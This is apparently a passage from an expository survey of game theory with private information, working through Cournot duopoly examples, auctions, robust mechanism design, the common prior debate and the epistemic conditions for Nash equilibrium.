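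These results require firms to choose a disclosure policy before they learn their costs, and any disclosure to be truthful. They also concern costs specific to each firm. If firms are unsure about the demand they all face, Gal-Or's abstract reports the opposite pattern, in which price-setters share their information and quantity-setters conceal it. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, likewise finds that quantity-setters reveal everything about firm-specific parameters and nothing about a common one.

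The reversal doesn't contradict the general result in Currarini and Feri's survey, *Information sharing in oligopoly*, that disclosure is always profitable if firms know their own costs exactly. That result doesn't cover price competition with private costs. The profit formula behind it has no term in which a firm's cost multiplies its rival's price, and price competition needs such a term because a higher rival price brings a firm more customers, each of whom costs money to serve.

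A price-setting firm that hasn't committed to secrecy may be unable to keep its costs secret. In the example, if firm 2 has high costs, it would rather prove them and earn 9 than stay silent and earn 6.25. Its rival can therefore infer low costs from silence, and firm 2 earns 17 on average instead of the 18.25 it would earn if its costs stayed secret.

With normally distributed costs, Darrough finds that unravelling is incomplete and that its extent depends on how similar the products are. In a numerical example, rivals are certain that each firm has learned its cost, and similarity is measured on a scale where 1 means perfect substitutes. Firms disclose their costs 99.8% of the time at 0.4, 75% at 0.8 and 5% at 0.99. The 5% figure is probably misleading, because the model lets firms sell negative quantities, and at 0.99 nearly half of the concealed costs are so high that a real firm would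 sell nothing.

There is little evidence on how well any of this describes real firms. Currarini and Feri attribute this to the difficulty of getting data on information sharing where it is illegal. Darrough observed in 1993 that American financial reports contained very little cost information, while Japanese firms typically broke down their manufacturing costs into materials, labour and overhead.

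### When ignorance is harmless

Firm 2's cost mattered in both markets because it affected what firm 2 did, which affected firm 1's best choice. In general, private information about a cost matters when the cost affects one player's action and that action affects the counterparty's best choice.

Applying this test means solving the game once for each possible cost, as if everyone knew it. If the counterparty's equilibrium action is the same every time, the actions found this way are still an equilibrium when the cost is private. The counterparty's action is best against what each type does, so it is also best whatever probabilities the counterparty assigns to the types. In the Cournot example, the counterparty's action was 2 for one cost and 4 for the other, so the game fails the test.

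Now suppose that firm 2 has a small factory and can't make more than 1 unit. With a cost of 6 it wants to make exactly 1, and with a cost of 0 it would like to make more but can't. Firm 2's profit is 1 if its cost is 6 and 7 if its cost is 0, but it makes 1 unit either way, so firm 1 produces 4 whether or not it knows the cost.

A private cost also leaves the counterparty's choice unchanged when the counterparty has a dominant strategy. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two suspects each choose whether to confess, and confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does. One suspect might have a private horror of betraying a friend. This could lead him to stay silent, which would make the other's sentence shorter, but the other would still confess.

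The uninformed player must be the one with the dominant strategy. In the matching game, each type of player 2 had a dominant strategy, but player 1 could still lose up to 0.75 by not knowing player 2's type.

In a two-person *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. It can choose a *maximin* strategy, the one with the best guaranteed expected payoff, without knowing the opponent's beliefs. With player 1's payoffs from the matching game, playing U with probability 1/4 guarantees an expected payoff of 0.75. If the game were zero-sum, the opponent could hold player 1 to 0.75 by playing L with probability 1/4, so player 1 would give up nothing by being cautious.

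The matching game isn't zero-sum, and playing cautiously in it can lower a player's expected payoff. If player 1 thinks that type L has a probability of 0.3, it expects 0.9 from U. The maximin argument also assumes that both players know the payoffs. If one player has private information about them, such as which of two payoff tables applies, the other can do worse for not knowing it, even in a zero-sum game.

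Some private information affects the counterparty's payoff directly as well as through the player's actions. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, describes an established firm facing a new competitor that is equally likely to be weak or strong. The established firm gets 50 if it colludes with the newcomer and 0 if it fights a strong one. If fighting a weak newcomer yields 1, the established firm should collude with either type, so its ignorance is harmless. If fighting a weak newcomer yields 60, it still colludes, because its expected payoff from fighting is only 30, but it would fight if it knew the newcomer was weak. The test for this kind of information is whether the counterparty's best action changes with the type itself, even if every type behaves the same way.

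A counterparty may also not need to know each private cost individually. *Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information* (Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka, 2015) studies Cournot firms that have private costs and see only a market price disturbed by random shocks. In the paper's equilibria, play over a long enough horizon converges to the complete-information outcome, although each firm learns only the average cost of its competitors.

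### Auctions and ex post equilibrium

In a sealed-bid *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth 60 to a bidder, bidding 60 is a dominant strategy. A higher bid changes the result only when the highest rival bid is above 60, and then the bidder wins at a loss. A lower bid changes it only when the highest rival bid is below 60, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. The bidder doesn't need to know what the painting is worth to anyone else.

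In a *first-price auction* the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder wants to bid just enough to win and has to guess how much that is. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In equilibrium each bids half its value, so a bidder with a value of 60 bids 30. If high values are more common, so that each bidder's value is distributed like the larger of two such draws, each bids two thirds of its value, and a bidder with a value of 60 bids 40. In a second-price auction that bidder would bid 60 in both cases.

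Some games fall between these two cases because a player needs to know the others' strategies but not how likely their types are. A set of strategies is an *ex post equilibrium* if each player's action is still a best response after the player learns everyone's type, provided that the others follow their strategies, a condition that a dominant strategy does not need.

For example, two companies might bid for an oil field in a second-price auction. To each company, the field is worth its own private survey result plus half of the other's. It is an ex post equilibrium for each to bid 1.5 times its own result. With results of 40 and 20, the bids are 60 and 30. The first company wins a field worth 40 + 10 = 50 and pays 30. The second would have to pay 60 to win a field worth 20 + 20 = 40, so neither regrets its bid. But bidding 1.5 times the result isn't a dominant strategy. If the second company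 had a result of 100 and mistakenly bid only 70, the first would lose with its bid of 60, when it could have paid 70 for a field worth 90.

The Cournot equilibrium with a private cost is not an ex post equilibrium. If firm 1 produced 3 units and then learned that firm 2 had produced 4.5, it would wish it had produced 2.25.

### Designing rules without knowing beliefs

The designer of an auction or contract can try to choose rules under which such ignorance does no harm. Much of *mechanism design*, the study of how to write rules for players with private information, instead assumes that the designer knows what the players believe. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the economist Robert Wilson objected that the resulting mechanisms depend on facts that all the players know in the model but may not know in reality. Economists often call this objection the *Wilson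 doctrine*.

An example shows how much a designer can gain from knowing players' beliefs. A seller can license a patent to two firms. A licence is worth either 80 or 100 to each firm, whether or not the other buys one. A firm with a value of 100 thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the other's value is also 100, and a firm with a value of 80 thinks that chance is 0.4. If the seller just asks each firm what a licence is worth to it and charges that amount, a firm with a value of 100 will claim 80 and save 20.

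The seller can stop this by attaching a bet to the price of 80. A firm that claims a value of 80 receives 80 if the other firm also claims 80, but pays an extra 120 if the other claims 100. A firm with a value of 80 expects 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 120 = 0 from the bet, so it is willing to accept the bet. A firm with a value of 100 that claims 80 expects 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 120 = −40, a bigger loss than the amount it would save by lying. Both types therefore tell the truth, and the seller collects the full value of every licence.

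Crémer and McLean showed in the 1980s that schemes of this kind work in a wide range of settings. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls their result a puzzle, because it suggests that private information often has no value to the people who hold it. But these schemes are fragile. If a firm with a value of 80 thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the other firm's value is 100, instead of 0.4, it expects to lose 20 on the bet and will refuse the licence.

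A seller who doesn't know the firms' beliefs could charge 80, which both types will accept whatever they believe about each other. If the two values are equally common, the seller gets 80 per firm instead of an average of 90. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a designer who knows how valuations are distributed, but judges each mechanism by the worst beliefs buyers might have, can't do better than the best dominant-strategy mechanism, provided a regularity condition holds.

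*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) explains why requiring honesty to be optimal under every belief leads to an ex post requirement, meaning that telling the truth must be best against each combination of the others' types. A player could be certain of any one of these combinations, so truth-telling must be best against each. Conversely, if it is best against each combination, it is best under every belief, since a player's expected payoff is an average over the combinations. If each player's payoff also depends only on its own type and the outcome, truth-telling becomes a dominant strategy.

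This argument covers mechanisms in which players report only their payoffs. A designer could also ask players what they believe and let the outcome depend on their answers. To find out when this helps, Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, compared the goals a designer can achieve in equilibrium for every type space, including those with unusual beliefs, with the goals achievable in an ex post equilibrium.

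The two sets of goals are the same in what Bergemann and Morris call separable environments. These include problems where the designer wants exactly one outcome for each combination of payoff types, and problems where players value money the same way at every level of wealth and the designer faces no limits on payments. In these environments, a goal that is achievable whatever the players believe has to satisfy the ex post conditions, even if the designer asks players about their beliefs.

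The equivalence can fail if several outcomes are acceptable, because the designer may then choose among them according to what the players believe. It also fails in some problems where the players' payments must balance, so that the designer can neither add money nor keep any. In those problems, a designer may be able to reach its goal for every type space but not in an ex post equilibrium.

Even where the equivalence holds, it guarantees only that one equilibrium produces the intended result, and the players might end up in a different one. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports that ruling out bad equilibria whatever the players believe requires strict ex post incentives and a contraction property, which limits how strongly each player's payoff can depend on the others' types.

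A designer often knows beliefs only approximately. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* assumes the designer knows a set that contains each type's beliefs, and looks for contracts that work for every belief in the set. In the licence example, if firms with a value of 80 might put the chance of facing a value of 100 anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45, the seller could make the bet slightly more generous and still deter lying. The wider the range of possible beliefs, the more the seller has to give away. When full extraction fails, the paper finds natural conditions under which the designer can do no better than offer a single contract.

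## Private beliefs and the dispute over common priors

In the duopoly with a private cost, both firms knew the probability firm 1 assigned to firm 2 having a low cost. That probability can be private too. Suppose firm 1 assigns probability p, which firm 2 doesn't know. Whatever its own cost, firm 2's expected value of p is p̄, and this is common knowledge.

The price is still 12 minus total output, firm 1's unit cost is 3, and firm 2's is 0 or 6. If firm 2 expects firm 1 to produce m on average, it makes (12 − m)/2 with a low cost and (6 − m)/2 with a high one. Firm 1 therefore expects firm 2 to make (6 + 6p − m)/2, and its own best output is

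q1 = 3 − 1.5p + m/4

Firm 2 can work out this formula but has to use p̄ in place of p, so m = 3 − 1.5p̄ + m/4, which gives m = 4 − 2p̄. Substituting this for m in firm 1's formula gives

q1 = 4 − 1.5p − 0.5p̄

If firm 2 knew p, firm 1 would produce 4 − 2p, as before. When p is private, a quarter of the effect of firm 1's belief comes from what firm 2 expects p to be. The table shows the outcome when p is 0.9 and firm 2 does have a low cost.

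| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 knows that p = 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4.18 | 24.01 |
| Firm 2 expects p to be 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.04 | 22.95 |

Firm 1 gains by keeping its pessimism secret, because firm 2 would produce more if it knew that firm 1 expected a strong rival and planned to produce less. If p were 0.1, firm 1 would want firm 2 to know p, because firm 2 would then produce less.

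A private belief works much like a private cost, except that learning someone else's belief can give you a reason to change your own. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 0.5 chance that firm 2 has a low cost, then learns that firm 1 puts the chance at 0.9. She has a reason to raise her estimate, since firm 1 may know something she doesn't. If she learns that firm 1's unit cost is 3, she has no reason to think her own company's cost should be 3. The dispute over common priors is about whether every difference in belief comes from a difference in information.

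### The case for a common prior

The *common prior assumption* turns Harsanyi's consistency condition into a claim about players in general. It holds that all their beliefs follow from one probability distribution, which each player has updated on its own information. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the best-known defence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

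1. A rational player has a probability for everything it is unsure about, and updates these probabilities by conditioning on what it learns.
2. Rational people who have always had exactly the same information would have the same probabilities.
3. If one took away everything that the players had learned separately, they would therefore agree, and the probabilities they agreed on would be the common prior.

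Most of the dispute is about premise 2, which Aumann calls the Harsanyi doctrine. He acknowledges that it doesn't follow from the Bayesian approach, which lets each person have personal probabilities as well as personal utilities. But he thinks probabilities differ from utilities, because people ask experts for probabilities, while it makes no sense to ask an expert what one's tastes should be. People also criticise each other for wishful thinking, which would be odd if a probability were just another taste.

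This seems right, but it shows only that some probabilities are better than others. Premise 2 requires a single best set of probabilities for any given body of information. Two experts can both avoid wishful thinking and still disagree about a new technology.

Premise 2 also doesn't imply that the players know they share a prior, or know what it is. Aumann argues separately that the priors in a model must be common knowledge, since a modeller can include any doubt about them in the state, just as doubts about Harsanyi's formulas can be included in the types. But his argument isn't evidence that real players know each other's priors.

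A common prior would change the duopoly with a private belief. Under a common prior, when firm 1 has a p of 0.9, firm 2 has a low cost nine times out of ten, so firm 2's own cost is evidence about p. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, a low-cost firm 2 expects it to be 0.82 and a high-cost one expects 0.18. In equilibrium, a firm 1 with a p of 0.9 then makes about 2.29 and a low-cost firm 2 makes about 4.79. Both figures lie between those in the table. The original version, in which firm 2 expects the same p̄ whatever its cost, is compatible with a common prior only if firm 2 is certain of p and right about it.

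### Agreement and trade

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This is true even if the two have quite different evidence.

In the proof, each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and she knows only which cell the true state is in. Let P be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge. P consists of whole cells of person 1, and also of whole cells of person 2. If it is common knowledge that person 1 gives an event a probability of x, she must give it x in every one of her cells within P. The event's probability given P is an average of her probabilities in those cells, so it is also x. By the same reasoning, if person 2's probability is y, the event's probability given P is y. They share the same prior, so x = y.

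Two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and an event that happens in states 1 and 4. Ann learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Bob learns only whether it is 4. If the true state is 1, Ann gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but the probabilities are not common knowledge. Bob thinks the state might be 3, in which case Ann would be unsure whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

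If they announce their probabilities in turn, the disagreement disappears. Bob announces 1/3, which shows that the state isn't 4. If it were 3, Ann would now know it and lower her probability to 0. She repeats 1/2, so Bob concludes that the state is 1 or 2 and raises his probability to 1/2.

Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions often keep disagreeing about probabilities. He didn't think this was conclusive, because each may suspect the other of a systematic bias in handling evidence. But a player with such a suspicion no longer assumes that the other's belief follows from the common prior, so this defence preserves the assumption only as an ideal, not as a description of what players believe.

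The *no-trade theorem* applies the same reasoning to prices. Suppose a buyer and a seller care only about expected value, and it is common knowledge that the buyer thinks an asset is worth more than 1.50 and the seller thinks it is worth less. The buyer's valuation is above 1.50 in each of her cells within P, so her average valuation given P is also above 1.50. Likewise, the seller's average valuation given P is below 1.50. This is a contradiction if they share a prior, because the two averages must then be equal.

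Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows how easily two parties without a common prior can find a trade from which both expect to gain. Suppose an asset is worth either 1 or 2. The seller gives the lower value a probability of 2/3, the buyer gives it 1/3, and neither has private information. The seller then values the asset at 4/3 and the buyer at 5/3. If they trade at 3/2, each expects to gain 1/6, and this is common knowledge.

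The duopoly with a private belief allows a similar bet. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, discuss an example by the economist Faruk Gul about whether it is raining, which has the same structure. In terms of the duopoly, firm 1's p is 0.4 or 0.5, and firm 2 thinks these are equally likely whatever its own cost. Consider a contract with these payments, which are Bonanno and Nehring's multiplied by 100:

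| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 has a low cost | 0 | 22 |
| Firm 2 has a high cost | 20 | 2 |

Firm 2 averages across a row, so it values the contract at 11 whatever its own cost. Firm 1 values it at 12, both when p is 0.4 (0.6 × 20) and when p is 0.5 (0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2). Firm 2 could sell firm 1 the contract for 11.50, and it would be common knowledge that both expected to gain. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, credits Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg with proving that, in general, players have a common prior exactly when there is no bet that every player expects to gain from, whatever its private information.

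Financial markets offer a test of this, and the evidence seems to count against common priors, because people trade enormous volumes of assets with others who must disagree about their value. But Hellman points out that the theorems could also fail for other reasons, such as differences in attitudes to risk, errors in reasoning, or a lack of common knowledge. Bets on sport are harder to explain in these ways, since few people take them to reduce a risk. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, cites them as an example of disagreement between people who have the same information.

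### Objections to the assumption

Aumann asked in 1987 why economists accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities, and Morris (1995) took up the question in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*. According to Hédoin, Morris concluded that most defences of the assumption were pragmatic. They were about what is convenient for economics and gave little reason to think that people have the same priors.

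One pragmatic defence of assuming common priors is that a theorist who could choose each player's prior freely could explain anything. Aumann illustrates this with a zero-sum game in which the column player pays the row player the amount shown.

| | Column plays safe | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays safe | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Row plays A | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Row plays B | −2 | −9 | 9 |

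Row can guarantee at least 1 by playing safe, and column can limit its loss to 1 in the same way. Without a common prior, both might avoid the safe action. Suppose that, whichever of A and B they choose, row thinks there is a 2/3 chance that they will match and column thinks there is a 2/3 chance that they won't. Each then expects to win 3 on average, more than the 2 it would expect from playing safe. Aumann objects that such a model hides the conflict between the players. However, two people who go to court because each expects to win are in much the same position, and a theory of lawsuits should probably allow for them.

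Against the pragmatic defence, Hédoin replies that a theorist who can choose utilities freely can also explain a great deal, and that economists choose them freely all the time. Hellman adds that different priors still restrict what can happen. For any two players in a finite model, he picks out a particular prior for each and calculates the expected value of an asset under each prior. If the players' actual valuations are common knowledge, they must differ by exactly as much as these expected values do. In Lipman's example, the difference is 1/3. As the two priors get closer together, the possible disagreement shrinks to zero, with Aumann's theorem as the limiting case.

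Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, makes the more radical objection that it is often unclear what the common prior assumption means. He considers two ways to read a model with a prior. On the first, there really was an earlier time when the players had no private information. The assumption then makes sense, but one can ask why the players should all have had the same beliefs then and known that they did. On the second, the states in the model only represent what the players now believe about each other. There may never have been a time when firm 2 did not know its own cost, so there may be no earlier beliefs for the common prior to describe.

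According to Hédoin, Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, because axiomatic theories often depend on situations that never occurred. Aumann then proved that players must have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and if any players with the same information have the same probabilities. As Hédoin says, this is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the common prior assumption, because the condition about players with the same information restates premise 2.

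Bonanno and Nehring have a better answer to Gul. They define a common prior entirely through the players' present beliefs, as the absence of any commonly known disagreement, including disagreement about the value of contracts like the one in the table. The assumption then has a clear meaning even if there was no earlier stage. But to justify it, a defender still has to explain why two players who know each other's opinions should never find a bet that both like.

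Hédoin also argues that premise 2 is least plausible for beliefs about other people. Suppose Ann knows a principle for choosing priors, such as treating symmetrical possibilities as equally likely. She can apply it directly to predict the roll of a die. But the right probability for what Bob will do depends on Bob's own beliefs, so she should rely on the principle there only if she thinks he uses it too. Hédoin suggests that people who do share a prior may get it from belonging to the same community, which would make the shared prior a fact about their culture rather than a requirement of rationality.

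### Matching beliefs up to any finite level

Harsanyi thought that some inconsistencies between players' beliefs might be spurious, and that a modeller could sometimes remove them by redefining the types to include more private information. Lipman starts with players who have different priors and constructs a model with a common prior, in which the players differ in their information instead. Each player's beliefs in the new model match those in the original up to any chosen finite level.

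In his asset example, the seller gave the low value a probability of 2/3 and the buyer gave it 1/3. A model with eight equally likely states can match their beliefs up to the second level. The asset is worth 1 in L1 to L4 and 2 in H1 to H4, and each trader learns which of three groups the state is in.

| Groups the seller can tell apart | Groups the buyer can tell apart |
|---|---|
| L1, L2, H1 | L1, H1, H2 |
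| L3, L4, H2 | L2, H3, H4 |
| H3, H4 | L3, L4 |

Suppose the true state is L1. Two of the three states in the seller's group have a low value, so the seller gives the low value a probability of 2/3, while the buyer gives it 1/3. Each also knows the other's probability. For example, the seller thinks the buyer is in the first or second group, and in both the buyer's probability is 1/3. But the seller isn't sure that the buyer knows the seller's probability. If the state were L2, the buyer would think the seller might be in the group {H3, H4} and certain of the high value. Doubling the number of states makes the beliefs match at one more level, but no finite number of states makes them match at every level.

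Lipman considers finite models in which the players' priors have the same *support*, meaning that they give positive probability to the same states. This condition rules out cases like a player who is certain that a cost is low and also certain that its rival thinks this is impossible. Lipman proves that when the condition holds, an observer who asked players about their beliefs, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, up to any finite level could never prove that they lacked a common prior.

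This makes the assumption look less restrictive, and Lipman concludes that giving it up is almost the same as giving up common knowledge. But his result doesn't justify assuming a common prior and expecting the same behaviour, as the eight-state example shows. Suppose both traders secretly write down whether they would trade at 3/2. A seller in {H3, H4} refuses, because the asset is worth 2. A buyer in {L2, H3, H4} could then get the asset only in L2, where it is worth 1, and refuses too, as does a buyer in {L3, L4}. A seller in {L3, L4, H2} could then sell only in H2, where the asset is worth 2, and also refuses. The remaining types could trade only in L1 and H1, where the average value is 3/2, so neither expects to gain.

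Each trader expected to gain 1/6 when their priors differed, but this expected gain disappears with a common prior and matching beliefs at two levels. Lipman warns that strategic behaviour can differ sharply between models that are close in this sense.

The result also depends on being able to add states. Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, keep the list of types fixed and vary only what each type believes. With at least two players, each with a finite number of types but at least two, the beliefs that fit a common prior form a very sparse set, and almost any small change to them destroys the common prior. In the simplest case, two players with two types each, a common prior requires the equation that Mertens and Zamir found. A modeller who gives players a short list of types and a common prior therefore makes a strong assumption, even though a model with enough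 extra types could imitate most other beliefs.

### Exploiting a mistaken belief

Under a common prior, players can be unlucky, but their beliefs are correct on average. If Firm 1 assigns a probability of 0.9 to its rival having a low cost, it will meet a high-cost rival one time in ten. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* (1968) shows how to exploit an opponent's mistaken belief, using a numerical example in which two players each have two possible types and two actions.

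A simpler game shows what this knowledge can be worth. In the zero-sum version of the matching game, player 2 pays player 1 an amount of 3 for U and L, 1 for D and R, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 can hold the average payment to 0.75 by playing L with probability 1/4. If player 1 wrongly thinks there is a 0.3 chance that player 2 has to play L, it expects at least 0.9 from U and at most 0.7 from D, so it plays U. A player 2 who knows about this mistake plays R and pays nothing. If it didn't know and played cautiously, it would pay 0.75 on average, so the knowledge is worth 0.75.

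Player 2 doesn't need to hide this knowledge from player 1, as long as player 1 keeps its mistaken belief. At a probability of 0.3, U remains player 1's best action whatever it expects a player 2 with a free choice to do. But if player 2 isn't sure that player 1 is mistaken, always playing R is risky, because player 2 loses 1 if player 1 plays D. Always playing R is better than playing cautiously only if the chance that player 1 plays U is more than 1/4.

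In the duopoly, a firm can gain from its rival's mistake without knowing about it. Suppose firm 2 has a high cost, but firm 1 assigns a probability of 0.9 to firm 2's cost being low and thinks firm 2 knows it believes this. Firm 1 produces 2.2. If firm 2 wrongly assumes that firm 1 knows its cost, it expects firm 1 to produce 4, so it produces 1 and earns 2.8. It would have earned only 1 if firm 1 had known. If firm 2 knows what firm 1 believes, it produces 1.9 and earns 3.61. Of the total gain of 2.61, firm 1's mistake alone accounts for 1.8, and firm 2's knowledge of the mistake adds 0.81.

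## What players must know about each other for a Nash equilibrium

In the last example, firm 1's mistaken belief led it to produce 2.2 units, when its best response to firm 2's actual output of 1.9 was 3.55. Nobody makes such a mistake in a Nash equilibrium. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) showed that reaching one usually requires much less than common knowledge of the game, of the players' rationality or of their strategies, which game theorists had often suggested was necessary.

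### When players know each other's actions

Players' actions can form a Nash equilibrium even if no player knows the others' payoffs. It is enough that each player is rational, knows its own payoff function and knows what the others will do, because each then chooses a best response to the others' actual actions.

In the Cournot duopoly, suppose firm 2's cost is 0. If firm 1 knows that firm 2 will produce 5, it produces 2, and if firm 2 knows that firm 1 will produce 2, it produces 5. These are the outputs under complete information, but firm 1 doesn't need to know firm 2's cost to choose its output.

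Firm 1 doesn't have to know that firm 2 is rational either. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin each choose C or D. Each gets 2 if both choose C, 1 if both choose D, and 0 otherwise. Both choose D, and each is certain that the other will. Rowena thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Colin is irrational, meaning that C would have been better for him given what he expects her to do. But D is her best response whatever his reasons, so they are still in equilibrium.

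Players might know each other's actions from long experience, or because one of them moves first. If firm 2 moves first and firm 1 sees its output, firm 1 still doesn't need to know firm 2's cost, but firm 2 now needs to know firm 1's cost to predict how firm 1 will respond. If firm 2's cost is 0, it does best to produce 7.5, and firm 1 responds by producing 0.75.

### When two players have to predict each other

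Players who move at the same time and lack such experience have only conjectures about each other. Aumann and Brandenburger treat a mixed strategy as such a conjecture. Rowena chooses a definite action rather than tossing a coin, and the probabilities describe Colin's uncertainty about her choice.

Their theorem for two players says that if the payoff functions, the players' rationality and their conjectures are all mutual knowledge, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. "Know" here means "assign probability 1 to". The proof is short:

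1. Take any action that Colin thinks Rowena might play, and call it a.
2. Colin is certain that Rowena is rational, and certain of her payoff function and of her conjecture about him. Since he also thinks a is possible, he must think it possible that she plays a while all of these things are true.
3. A rational player with that payoff function and that conjecture plays a only if it is a best response to the conjecture. So every action in Colin's conjecture is a best response to Rowena's conjecture.
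4. By the same reasoning, every action in Rowena's conjecture is a best response to Colin's. Read as mixed strategies, the two conjectures are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

Step 3 uses all three premises. If Colin weren't certain that Rowena is rational, he might expect her to play *a* by mistake.

In the duopoly with a private cost, the firms' conjectures can fail to be an equilibrium because firm 1 doesn't know firm 2's payoffs. Suppose firm 2's cost is 0. Firm 1 thinks firm 2 is equally likely to produce 4.5 or 1.5, and firm 2 is sure that firm 1 will produce 3. These conjectures and the firms' rationality can be common knowledge. But 1.5 is a best response to 3 only for a firm with a cost of 6, so the conjectures aren't an equilibrium of the game the firms are actually playing.

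Knowing each other's conjectures matters too. Suppose Rowena expects Colin to play C and Colin expects Rowena to play D. Each matches the move they expect, so Rowena plays C, Colin plays D, and both get 0. Each knows the other's payoffs and that the other is rational, but neither knows what the other expects.

A player needs to know only its own objective if it can see the counterparty's action or has learned it. If it has to work out the action by reasoning, it also needs to know the counterparty's objective and conjecture.

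### Three or more players

With three players, two may disagree about the third, and Aumann and Brandenburger show that there is a problem even if they agree. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins 1 if the coins match, and Colin wins 1 if they don't. Matt can either bet on a match, which pays him 3 if he is right and 0 if wrong, or take a safe payment of 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads with probability 1/2. A bet would then pay Matt 1.5 on average, so he takes the 2.

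Now suppose Matt thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but that the coins have a 3/4 chance of matching. The bet is worth 2.25 to him, so he bets. Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, and both expect Matt to bet. The game, the players' rationality and all their conjectures can be common knowledge, and any two players agree about what the third will do. Yet the conjectures aren't an equilibrium, because betting wouldn't be Matt's best response if the coins were independent.

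The missing premise is a common prior. Matt puts the probability of a match at 3/4, Rowena puts it at 1/2, and these probabilities are common knowledge. Aumann's agreement theorem rules out such a disagreement between players who share a prior. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that with three or more players, the conjectures form an equilibrium if the players have a common prior, their payoff functions and rationality are mutual knowledge, and their conjectures are common knowledge. The added premises ensure that everyone has the same conjecture about any given player and that each player treats the others' actions as independent, which Matt did not. In another version of the example, the players have a common prior and know each other's conjectures, but the conjectures aren't common knowledge, and Matt still bets.

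### Doubts about the premises

Aumann and Brandenburger suggest how one player could know what another expects, using the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics about how customers bargain, and she knows what they are, so she knows his conjecture about her. Aumann and Brandenburger admit that the example has pros and cons. It seems to work best where one side faces many similar people, and less well for two firms that have never competed before.

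In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul have "some doubts" about Nash equilibrium with two players because it requires mutual certainty about conjectures. They point out that this premise implies that each player is right about what the other expects. Two people can both be certain of something false, but not of a false claim about their own conjectures, because each knows their own. With more than two players, Dekel and Gul have serious doubts, because the premises combine a common prior with commonly known conjectures, which they find "peculiar".

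Dekel and Gul also see a difficulty with private costs. If there really was an earlier stage at which firm 2 didn't know its cost, the theorem can apply to whole rules, such as "produce 4.5 if the cost is low and 1.5 if it is high". The payoffs from these rules, averaged over the possible costs, are then mutual knowledge. If there was no such stage, the payoff functions are not mutual knowledge and the theorem doesn't apply. They knew of no similar result for Bayesian Nash equilibrium in that case.

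In *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, Ismail (2022) goes further and argues that players often can't know both that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs will be correct. Applied to the duopoly with a known cost of 0, the argument would be that firm 1 knows firm 2 will predict its output correctly and respond to it. If firm 1 produces 3, firm 2 will therefore produce 1.5, and firm 1 will earn 4.5 instead of the 4 it earns in equilibrium. But if firm 2 produces 1.5, firm 1 would rather produce 2.25, so firm 2's prediction of 3 was wrong.

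This depends on what Ismail calls objective rationality, which lets firm 1 assume that firm 2's prediction will stay correct whatever firm 1 does. Dekel and Gul, discussing similar paradoxes, reject this kind of assumption. A player who considers doing something unexpected can't assume that others have expected it. That seems right when the firms choose at the same time, since firm 2 won't produce less just because firm 1 changes its mind.

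### What remains without known conjectures

Suppose the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, but no player knows what the others expect. Players can still rule out some actions, because a rational player never chooses an action that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. If everyone knows this, nobody plays an action that is a best response only to actions already ruled out, and so on. The actions that survive every round are *rationalizable*. Dekel and Gul credit Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce with showing in 1984 that these are the actions players can choose when payoffs and rationality are common knowledge.

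With a known cost of 0 for firm 2, the rounds narrow the outputs as follows:

| Round | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4.5 | 0 to 6 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3.75 to 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 to 2.625 | 3.75 to 5.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 to 2.625 | 4.6875 to 5.25 |

The ranges shrink towards 2 and 5, the Nash equilibrium. In round 1, each firm needs to know only its own cost. In round 2, it must also know the other's cost and that the other is rational. In round 3, it must also know that the other knows its cost and knows that it is rational, and each further round requires one more level of knowledge. If firm 2's cost is private, but everyone knows that the probability of a low cost is 1/2, the same method leads to the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In these markets, common knowledge of rationality can replace knowledge of each other's conjectures.

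In many games, eliminating actions that are never a best response does not narrow down what the players will do. When Rowena and Colin choose between C and D, each action is a best response to itself, so neither can be eliminated. The method also eliminates nothing when they show coins.

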